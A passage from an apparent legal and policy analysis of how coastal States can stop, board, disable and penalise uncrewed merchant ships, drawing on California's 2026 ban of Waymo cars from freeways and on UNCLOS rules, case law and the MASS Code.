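From 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the ride-hailing company Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were using their patrol cars to hold back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site caused no collisions or injuries.

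The DMV's main stated reason for the ban was that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones, so it is not simply a punishment for disobeying the police. The traffic break is still the closest road parallel to a ship that sails on after an order. The officers gave their order by the way they drove, and the car had to recognise it by sight. A geofencing message would help little there, because a traffic break moves along the road and may end before anyone can mark it on a map. A coast guard boat that flashes its lights and crosses ahead of an uncrewed ship also relies on the software, or an operator watching the cameras, to recognise the order.

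The DMV could act within six days of the construction incident because Waymo needs the agency's permit to operate. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how the DMV added a freeway restriction to that permit. Waymo, which had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026, then suspended them in its other markets too, although the order covered only California. Suspending one kind of operation everywhere makes sense for a fleet of cars or ships that shares software, because a fault in one may be in all of them.

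### What carries over to ships

California's rules depend on facts about cars and about the state's own powers, and only some of these have an equivalent at sea.

| On California's roads | At sea | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody responds to emergency crews within 30 seconds | The container ship travels 216 metres in that time | Yes, if the centre always has somebody on duty |
| The company directs its cars out of a closed area | Ships in one area may belong to many companies | Yes, if the traffic service can reach every centre |
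| A car at 65 miles an hour can brake to a halt in about 60 metres and stay there | A ship takes hundreds of metres and then drifts | No |
| The regulator can restrict the company's permit | The flag State issues the ship's certificates | Only partly, through conditions for entering a port |
| Police can send the company a notice | The company may be abroad | Yes for local operators, less so for passing ships |

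The strongest reason not to copy a car's emergency stop is that ships need much more distance to stop. The difference in permits may matter more over time, since California can keep a company off its freeways until it fixes a fault, while a coastal State has much less power over a foreign ship that never enters its ports.

### Stop requests and exclusion zones

A stop request would adapt California's time limits to ships. The authority would send it to the ship and the remote operations centre at the same time. The centre would have 30 seconds to answer, and two minutes to begin complying or give a safety reason for not complying. If it did neither, the ship's software would find a safe way to slow down and stop. The master could cancel the stop at any point, and the ship would record the reason.

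The container ship would travel about 1.4 nautical miles if it sailed on for two minutes and then made an emergency stop, so the two-minute limit works if the edge of the closed area is three miles ahead. If the edge were one mile ahead, the ship would have to begin stopping within seven seconds. A ship that close should start slowing as soon as the request arrives, if it can do so safely.

A stop request would fail if the link were down and the software also had a fault. If the link were down 1% of the time and the software mishandled 1% of requests, about one request in 10,000 would fail, assuming the two problems were independent. They might not be, because a cyberattack or an electrical fault on board could cause both. This risk would remain if authorities had no direct way to cut the engine, but it seems acceptable unless trials find that such failures are common.

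An exclusion zone suits an emergency that affects many ships. The authority would broadcast the zone's boundaries, and the navigation software of every equipped ship would treat the area as water to avoid. This fits the practice of stating the required result and leaving the manoeuvre to the ship.

The message would need to give the zone's boundary and an expiry time, with regular updates, because people in the water drift. A one-knot current would carry them a nautical mile in an hour. The message would also need to tell ships already inside the zone whether to leave or stay still. A ship too close to stop before entering should reply at once with what it can do instead.

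Avoiding a collision or grounding would have to take priority over staying out of the zone, because software that treated the boundary as absolute might turn into shallow water, or into the tanker, to avoid crossing it. The authority also needs a way to let particular ships in. If the rescue centre requisitions the container ship to shelter survivors, a zone meant to protect those survivors should not keep it out.

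Ports would be a sensible place to try both ideas. Ships there move slowly, tugs can hold one that stops badly, and the port has some control over who enters. A British harbour authority could perhaps use harbour directions to require uncrewed ships to carry equipment that accepts stop requests. A Norwegian traffic centre might make this equipment a condition of permission to enter. A trial should record how quickly centres answer, how many requests are false and how often a stop creates a new danger. A port has no such control over a foreign ship that is only passing by, so the flag State would have to require the equipment.

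## Boarding and the use of force against a ship without a crew

In the last of the running case's four orders, a coast guard vessel tells the container ship to accept a boarding party. No crew is aboard to meet the officers, and the master who could object is in another country. The officers need a legal power to board, and whether they have one depends on where the ship is and what they suspect.

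### Powers to stop and board in each zone

The table gives the main rules under UNCLOS for a foreign merchant ship.

| Zone | When the coastal State may stop or board | Could it board the container ship? |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, to 12 nautical miles | The ship's passage is not innocent, or the ship has broken certain coastal laws | Probably, if the ship ignored a binding order |
| Contiguous zone, to 24 | Customs, tax, immigration or health laws are at stake | Not for ignoring an order |
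| Exclusive economic zone, to 200 | The ship has broken rules on fishing or other resources, or caused serious pollution | Not for ignoring an order |
| High seas | The flag State agrees, or one of a few exceptions applies | Not for ignoring an order |

Passage through the territorial sea is innocent as long as it does not harm the coastal State's peace, good order or security. If a ship's passage does cause such harm, the State may stop, inspect, divert or detain the ship. Breaking a local traffic rule usually does not, as Stępień and Rivera León (2025) explain in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*. The State can then make the ship follow the rule but cannot order it to leave. Boarding the container ship to stop it short of the ferry arguably stays within that limit, because the officers would only be carrying out the traffic service's order. They would have less authority to do so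 in an international strait, where a coastal State generally may not impede ships in transit.

A coastal State has less power to enforce pollution rules against ships farther offshore. In the territorial sea, it may physically inspect a ship if it has clear grounds for believing that the ship has broken those rules. In the exclusive economic zone, it may at first ask only for the ship's identity and its last and next ports. It may inspect the ship after a substantial discharge that causes or threatens significant pollution, if the ship refuses to answer or gives a plainly false answer. It may detain the ship only with clear evidence of a discharge that causes or threatens major damage. An uncrewed ship with a broken communications link could easily look like a ship that is refusing to answer.

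A separate rule covers accidents. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. Two years later governments agreed a treaty that lets a coastal State act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after a casualty. Article 221 of UNCLOS preserves this right if the State's measures are in proportion to the damage. Its definition of a casualty includes an incident that creates an imminent threat of material damage to a ship, so a ship about to hit a ferry might qualify before the collision. But the power exists to protect coasts from pollution, so danger to the ferry's passengers would not be enough.

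Article 110, the right of visit, allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas or in the exclusive economic zone on reasonable suspicion of piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting or lack of nationality, and on a few other grounds. Ignoring a rescue centre or failing to respond at all is not one of them. A ship that answers nobody and shows no flag may look stateless, but the name and number on the container ship's hull should soon resolve any doubt about its nationality.

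Beyond the 12-mile limit, the best legal way to board a registered ship is usually with consent. The flag State can give it by telephone. The master can also invite the officers on board, although governments disagree about whether a master's consent is enough for a search.

### A signal to stop when the only listener is ashore

When a ship breaks the law in the 12-mile territorial sea, Article 111 gives warships, military aircraft and marked government vessels a right of hot pursuit, which lets them chase the ship onto the high seas and arrest it there. They need good reason to believe that the ship has broken the coastal State's laws. The chase must start before the ship leaves the territorial sea, continue without interruption and end if the ship enters another country's territorial sea. Coombs (2016), in a doctoral thesis on hot pursuit, concludes that States can use agreements with each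 other to reach offenders who would otherwise get away.

The chase may begin only after "a visual or auditory signal to stop", given at a distance from which the foreign ship can see or hear it. If the container ship ignores the order to stop and heads straight out to sea from five nautical miles offshore, it reaches the 12-mile limit in 30 minutes. A patrol boat that leaves the coast at once at 30 knots catches up after 19 minutes. If the boat leaves 15 minutes later, it is still 4.5 miles astern when the ship crosses the limit, which is too far for a loudhailer but well within radio range.

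Radio probably counts as a valid way to order a ship to stop. The drafters of the rule in the 1950s deliberately left out radio messages because a State could send them from any distance. In the *Arctic Sunrise* case of 2015, about a Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized, the arbitrators interpreted the rule in light of its purpose and modern technology, and accepted a stop order sent by VHF radio. Russia still lost on this point because it had interrupted the chase.

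A signal to stop an uncrewed ship should satisfy article 111 if the link works and the operator ashore hears or sees the signal through the ship's microphone, camera or radio, since it was given from close by and reached somebody who could stop the ship. A telephone call to the remote operations centre is less likely to satisfy it, even though it reaches the operator faster. No signal reached the ship itself, and the coast guard could have called from anywhere, which is the abuse that the drafters wanted to prevent.

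If the link is down, the ship's equipment receives the signal but no person does. A court should still accept the signal if a properly equipped ship would have received it at that distance, although the owner could argue that it doesn't count because nobody heard it. Article 111 requires a signal that "the foreign ship" could see or hear, and the pursuit of a conventional ship would still be lawful if its crew was asleep or had turned off the radio. Petrig (2023), in *Maritime Security in the Age of Autonomous Ships*, also notes that the article refers to a ship that has broken the law, not to a person. This reading is easier to accept for a power to chase a ship than for the American heave-to offence, for which a person can be imprisoned.

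No court seems to have ruled on the point, so a careful coast guard would signal by light, sound and radio near the ship, then call the centre, and record the time and position of each. The traffic service's earlier order to stop would not start a hot pursuit, because only certain vessels and aircraft, not a control room ashore, may carry one out.

### Whether enforcement presumes people on board

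Stępień and Rivera León argue that maritime enforcement has long presumed "physicality", meaning the physical presence of seafarers. When a State stops or detains a conventional ship, it also gets hold of the captain and crew. An uncrewed ship moves in the State's waters while the person responsible for it is elsewhere. They add that detaining a ship in a foreign port cannot punish the software that runs it.

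They are right about software, but this weakens enforcement less than it seems to. Detention works on conventional ships largely because the owner loses money every day the ship is held, and so does the owner of an uncrewed ship. However, the State no longer has anyone on board who can answer questions, open a door and, if necessary, stand trial.

Petrig looks at how treaties word their offences. Some provisions, such as article 111, refer to what a ship does and fit uncrewed ships fairly easily. Others use the neutral word "person". The definition of piracy is harder to apply because it requires an act by "the crew or the passengers of a private ship". A person steering by remote control might count as crew, but somebody who launched a self-navigating craft days earlier probably would not.

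Many lawyers would solve such problems by interpreting old treaties in light of new technology. Petrig (2021), in *Autonomous offender ships and international maritime security law*, urges restraint when the text defines a crime, because people are entitled to know in advance what is criminal. A court that stretched "crew" to include anyone controlling the ship remotely would weaken the rule of law.

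Klein, a professor at UNSW Sydney, is more willing to rely on existing powers. According to UNSW's *Navigating the future*, warships may in future use the right of visit to stop and search autonomous craft they suspect of illegal activity, and Klein also describes the power of hot pursuit. In *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Klein and three co-authors were more cautious about very small craft, and were not persuaded by the arguments that a captured American underwater glider was a "ship".

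These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a power over a ship and a power to punish a person raise different problems. Existing law can readily cover stopping and boarding a 120-metre container ship, which is plainly a ship whether or not anybody is on it. It is harder to convict an operator ashore under a rule that says "on board". Stępień and Rivera León's call for new forms of enforcement is therefore most persuasive where the State wants to act against the operator.

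### Jurisdiction over the remote centre

The container ship's operator works in a third country. The coastal State can seize the ship, but there is nobody aboard to arrest. The flag State has jurisdiction over the ship but cannot send its police into the third country. Petrig calls this a serious enforcement gap, which only cooperation with the third country can close.

National criminal law may have the same gap. Australia's trafficking offence, for example, covers a person who "transports the substance" but does not mention somebody who does so remotely, according to UNSW's *Our laws aren't ready for ‘narco-drones’ in drug trafficking* (2022). Prosecutors might have to charge the operator with aiding and abetting instead. Coito, a US Coast Guard officer, writes in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2021) that the main American law on drug smuggling at sea applies to people on board a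 vessel, and that the operator of a remote-controlled smuggling craft is exceedingly difficult to identify. The operator of a merchant ship under the MASS Code should be easier to find, through the ship's list of approved centres.

Stępień and Rivera León propose basing jurisdiction on the State where the centre is, or where the company that owns it is registered. They also suggest a looser "dynamic" arrangement, in which the State best placed to enforce the law would do so. A third idea is to treat staff ashore as if they were in the coastal State's territorial sea, backed by duties of extradition and assistance.

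The argument for the first proposal is practical. Police in the centre's country can enter the control room, secure the logs and tell the operator to stop the ship. They can already do some of this under ordinary territorial jurisdiction, if their own law makes the operator's conduct an offence. The proposal would add authority over the ship itself.

That addition has drawbacks. A ship may use several centres on one voyage, so the State in charge could change at every handover, perhaps during the emergency. Two States might give opposite orders. Companies could also move their centres to countries that rarely enforce the rules, much as Stępień and Rivera León foresee "autonomous" flags of convenience, meaning registers that use weak rules to attract owners. "Best placed to enforce" is worse in one respect, because a master needs to know whose order is binding before there is time to argue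 over which State is best placed.

Petrig would keep the flag State in charge and require the centre to have its seat, real operations and staff in that State. This would close the gap without changing the basic rule of jurisdiction. It would also forbid the arrangement in the running case and round-the-clock operation by centres in different time zones.

In 2023 Petrig saw the future MASS Code as an opportunity to define this link, but IMO did not take it. The adopted Code provides only for "a suitable location to enable the safe and secure remote operation", and the space for the centre's location on the model certificate reads "Physical address or other". As a modest first step, flag States could approve a foreign centre only if its host country has agreed to act on urgent requests. The agreement could cover passing on an order, preserving data and questioning staff, and would not change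 anyone's jurisdiction.

### Checking a ship without boarding it

Officers may not need to go on board to find out whose ship it is. They can read the markings on the hull from a distance, which Petrig considers plainly lawful. Since 2006, Liberia, one of the largest flag States, has treated electronic certificates of registry as originals if officials can verify them online. The MASS Code calls for remote operations centres to be able to share a ship's certificates, so a coast guard could ask for them by email before its boat arrives.

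The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records disagreement among its experts about whether the right of visit lets a State verify a ship's nationality by cyber means, such as breaking into its computers to read the same documents. Some thought this less intrusive than a boarding. Others objected that the right assumes a visit on board, and that officers might see more than they need. An intrusion could also disrupt the ship's systems. If the suspicion proved unfounded and the owner never learned who was responsible, the owner could not claim the compensation that article 110 provides for.

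### Getting on board and working safely

The crew of a conventional ship help a boarding party by slowing down, holding a steady course and hanging a ladder over the side. The container ship has nobody aboard to hang a ladder, and its deck may be several metres above the patrol boat. If the operator at the control centre answers, they can at least slow the ship and turn it so that its hull shelters the boat. If nobody answers, the party has to hook its own ladder onto the moving ship or come down from a helicopter.

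Locked doors are the next obstacle for boarding officers. The Code calls for protection against unauthorised access but does not require a way in for officials. A sensible owner would fit a ladder that the operator can lower and doors that the operator can unlock, and would keep a plan of the ship where responders can get it. Otherwise the officers may have to cut through a door without knowing what is behind it.

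Some compartments could kill members of a boarding party. The Code calls for crews or outsiders to be able to isolate fire-extinguishing systems, and to check that they have done so, before anyone enters. People who board should also get fire safety information and instructions. These measures help only if the party has the information before it reaches the compartment door. The link between outside responders and the centre, which the Code also calls for, could be used to provide it.

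The ship may also start moving. Petrig quotes Commander Caroline Tuckett, a Royal Navy legal adviser, who asked in 2021 what would stop an uncrewed vessel from sailing off with the boarding team. Crewed ships have done this. In 1961 the skipper of the Scottish trawler Red Crusader deliberately made off with two Danes whom a fisheries frigate had put on board near the Faroe Islands. An uncrewed ship might do it because the link had come back and the software had resumed the voyage.

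Paragraph 24.2.7 of the Code comes close to preventing this by calling for measures to stop machinery from being started remotely or automatically while "authorized persons on board" are operating or servicing it. The drafters probably had repair workers in mind. A coast guard officer has the State's authority but may not be entered in the company's system. The Code should count officials with a legal power to board as authorised. It should also require that the lock on the machinery work from the ship, with a switch that the boarding party can find and keep control of. The lock should not need the remote centre's approval, because the centre may be the source of the danger.

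The party may be able to avoid the engine room by having a tug hold the ship. Under paragraph 23.2.4 of the Code, the emergency towing arrangements in SOLAS should apply to every autonomous ship, and the ship should be able to deploy them remotely or automatically if there is no other quick way to do so. A towline that drops within reach of a patrol boat or tug would let responders control the ship without entering it. This is probably the Code's most useful provision for a ship that has stopped answering, provided that the equipment also works without the centre.

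The rule on where the master must be needs an exception for boardings, as it does for rescued survivors, because a master in another country cannot join officers who have just boarded the ship.

### When the alarm takes a rescuer for an attacker

Paragraph 12.5 of the Code calls for means of detecting physical intrusion by unauthorised people, physical attacks on the ship and interference with its computers. A coast guard team and a gang of pirates produce much the same sensor readings, because both approach fast from astern and climb over the rail with tools and probably weapons.

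A company worried about pirates might program its ship to speed up, turn sharply, lock its doors and stop accepting outside commands. But if a boarding party is sent to rescue survivors, a sharp turn could throw someone off the ladder, and the locked doors could trap the survivors inside.

The events could also reinforce one another. If the officers board because the link has failed, the alarm records an intrusion during a loss of communications, which looks like a coordinated attack. The ship then responds to the officers as it would to attackers, by entering its fallback state for a security incident. If that state is holding position, the thrusters start and stop without warning beside the patrol boat.

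The owner can avoid most of this by separating detection from response. The ship should immediately send the operator an alarm with pictures, and the operator can call the coast guard to check whether the boarding is genuine. Until a person has decided how to respond, the ship should not do anything that could injure someone on the ladder. Slowing down gently is safer than speeding up, even if it sometimes makes boarding easier for pirates.

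Authorities could send the ship a signed electronic message that an official party is coming. An international convention against attacks on shipping also requires boarding officers to show identification to the master. Petrig points out that nobody on an empty ship can check a badge, and suggests that some form of electronic authentication might replace it. The party could also hold its identification up to a camera, but this only works if the operator can see the picture and knows what a genuine badge looks like.

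### Limits on force

UNCLOS has few rules on how much force officers may use to stop a ship, so the limits come mainly from decided cases. In 1929 a US Coast Guard cutter chased the I'm Alone, a Canadian ship smuggling alcohol, into the Gulf of Mexico and sank it, and one of the crew drowned. The commissioners who examined the case accepted that the Coast Guard could use necessary and reasonable force to board, search and seize the ship and bring it into port. If such force had sunk the ship accidentally, the United States might have been blameless, but they found in 1935 that sinking it on purpose was unjustified.

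The M/V Saiga was a tanker that supplied fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinean patrol boats caught it in 1997 and fired live ammunition without first giving the usual signals and warnings. In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that officers must avoid force as far as possible and, where they cannot, must use no more than is reasonable and necessary. They should first signal the ship to stop, then try measures such as shots across the bow. They may fire at the ship only if those measures fail, and they must first give a warning and make every effort not to endanger life.

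The tribunal also criticised what the Guineans did after boarding. Although nobody resisted, they fired on deck and used gunfire to stop the engine, damaging the ship and badly injuring two people. A boarding party that cannot find the engine controls on an uncrewed ship may also be tempted to use gunfire to stop the engine, which is another reason for a marked switch on deck.

### Whether officers may disable an empty ship sooner

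One argument for disabling an empty ship sooner is that much of the tribunal's caution concerned human life, and damage to an engine is a smaller loss than a death. Some of the usual steps may also achieve nothing. For example, software may not notice a shot across the bow that would frighten a crew. If the operator has heard the order and refused, or nobody at the centre answers, waiting only brings the ship closer to the ferry.

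Officers rarely know that a ship is empty. It may have repair workers on board, stowaways in a container, or survivors who have just climbed aboard from the water. Staff at the remote control centre can tell officers who should be on board, if they respond. Petrig mentions sensors that can detect people in cargo holds, but few patrol boats will have them ready in an emergency.

Whether officers should fire to disable a ship depends heavily on why they want to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that somebody is on board and a 10% chance that disabling fire would kill that person. Firing then carries a 0.2% risk of killing somebody. If the ship has a 5% chance of killing somebody in the water, and firing would prevent this half the time, it reduces that risk by 2.5 percentage points and so lowers the overall risk of death. If the officers only want to enforce a fine,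 nothing offsets the 0.2% risk, and they should follow the ship and wait.

A ship coasts a long way after losing its engine, so officers would also have to disable it several miles from the ferry, when there is still time to call the centre or send a boarding party. Shots fired close to the ferry, where the need is greatest, would come too late to stop the ship.

A disabled ship that drifts ashore or into other traffic may leak fuel, and some of its containers may hold chemicals that burn or explode. Article 225 of UNCLOS forbids States to endanger navigation or expose the marine environment to an unreasonable risk when they use their enforcement powers against foreign ships. Officers should know what the ship is carrying and have a tug on the way before they fire at it. Under the Code, owners should consider special arrangements for transferring cargo information and for emergency response.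 These could include sending the coast guard a list of dangerous goods.

On balance, the absence of a crew can justify disabling the ship sooner after a warning, if lives are in danger and the officers have good evidence that nobody is on board. The officers still need to warn the ship, and they should warn the centre too. The absence of a crew also gives them no power to stop a ship where UNCLOS gives none. Deliberately sinking the ship would still be very hard to justify, because a sunken ship can pollute for years and the officers could usually have towed it instead.

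Klein takes a similar position on drug-smuggling craft. A March 2026 opinion piece listed on Baird Maritime's *Natalie Klein* page is headlined "Yes, it's legal to shoot 'narco-subs' – but the law has better options".

### Jamming as a legal question

A coast guard might consider jamming the ship's link to its remote control centre instead of shooting. No treaty rule specifically covers jamming an uncrewed merchant ship to stop it. The State would need the same legal power as for any other way of stopping the ship, and jamming would have to be necessary and reasonable, because it can leave a large ship with no human control.

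The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio, also requires States to avoid harmful interference with one another's radio services. Interference rarely affects only one ship, and near the ferry it could disrupt distress calls and the rescue boats' navigation.

Jamming would also cut the ship off from its master, the one person with a duty to obey. A State that jammed the ship could hardly prosecute the master for failing to stop it, and might be responsible for whatever the ship did next. Jamming a merchant ship whose control centre is known is therefore hard to justify except against an immediate threat to life, such as a ship that attackers have taken over.

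### Seizures of uncrewed craft

States have seized uncrewed craft several times, but none of the well-known cases involved a merchant ship.

| Seizure | Craft | Justification given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, December 2016 | US Navy underwater glider in the South China Sea | An unidentified object might endanger navigation | China returned it within days |
| Iran, August and September 2022 | US Navy surface drones in the Gulf and the Red Sea | The craft were a danger to shipping | Iran released them within about a day |
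| Spain, July 2022 | Underwater drones built to carry drugs | Drug trafficking | Police kept the craft as evidence |
| Colombia, July 2025 | Semi-submersible with a satellite antenna and no drugs on board | Suspected drug trafficking | The navy kept the craft |

After the Chinese seizure, the United States called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back, as Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. This immunity bars other States from arresting or searching a State's ships on non-commercial service. Fletcher and colleagues advise the US Navy to insist that its uncrewed craft are vessels, because a State that denies they are vessels can also deny them UNCLOS protection.

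A State that calls a craft an object in order to keep it cannot easily invoke the rights of visit and hot pursuit to board it, because those rights apply to ships. The container ship avoids this dispute because of its size and registration. It also lacks sovereign immunity, since it belongs to a company and carries cargo for profit.

The drug cases are closer to ordinary policing. *"Narco-Drones" Are Here, and Our Maritime Laws Aren't Ready* (Klein and McLaughlin, 2022) reports that the Spanish craft could each carry around 200 kilograms. No government defended the smugglers' craft, so nobody tested the legal basis for seizing them. The flag State of a seized container ship would probably complain at once, and could ask an international court or tribunal to rule on the seizure.

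A coastal State could still use China's and Iran's explanation. A merchant ship drifting without a link really would be a hazard to navigation, and the State might take it in tow on that ground. This would be reasonable inside the territorial sea. Farther out, the State would do better to get the flag State's consent or show that the ship threatened to pollute its coast.

### Penalties after the event

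A State that could not stop the ship in time may be able to impose penalties later. If the ship calls at one of its ports, the authorities can inspect it and, where their law allows, detain it until the owner fixes the fault or pays. Stępień and Rivera León note that detention usually harms the crew through stress and delayed crew changes. Detaining an uncrewed ship avoids this harm, so the authorities can do it with fewer qualms. They should keep the machinery locked on board so that nobody ashore can sail the ship away.

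The flag State can also withdraw the ship's certificates. The MASS Code lists three events that end a certificate's validity: missed surveys, missing endorsements and a transfer to another flag. Disobeying an order is not among them, so the flag State would have to rely on its own law or on evidence that the ship no longer meets the Code. Because a transfer ends the certificate, an owner who changes flag to avoid an investigation has to satisfy the new flag State from the beginning.

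Action against the remote operations centre could affect a whole fleet, even if only one ship ignored an order. The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. If a flag State withdraws one, it should review that ship's own certificate and any others it has issued to the centre. But the Code does not extend the review to certificates from other flag States, so the centre may go on running ships for them. Flag States that share a centre should tell each other when they withdraw a certificate.

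Refusing entry to port is the coastal State's simplest penalty, because foreign merchant ships generally have no right to enter unless they are in distress. European and North Atlantic countries that inspect ships together already ban vessels that sail despite a detention order. They could also ban an uncrewed ship that ignored a rescue service's orders, until its owner showed in a test with the traffic service that the ship would respond. Container ships depend on port calls for revenue, so a ban from a whole region's ports would cost the owner far more than most fines.
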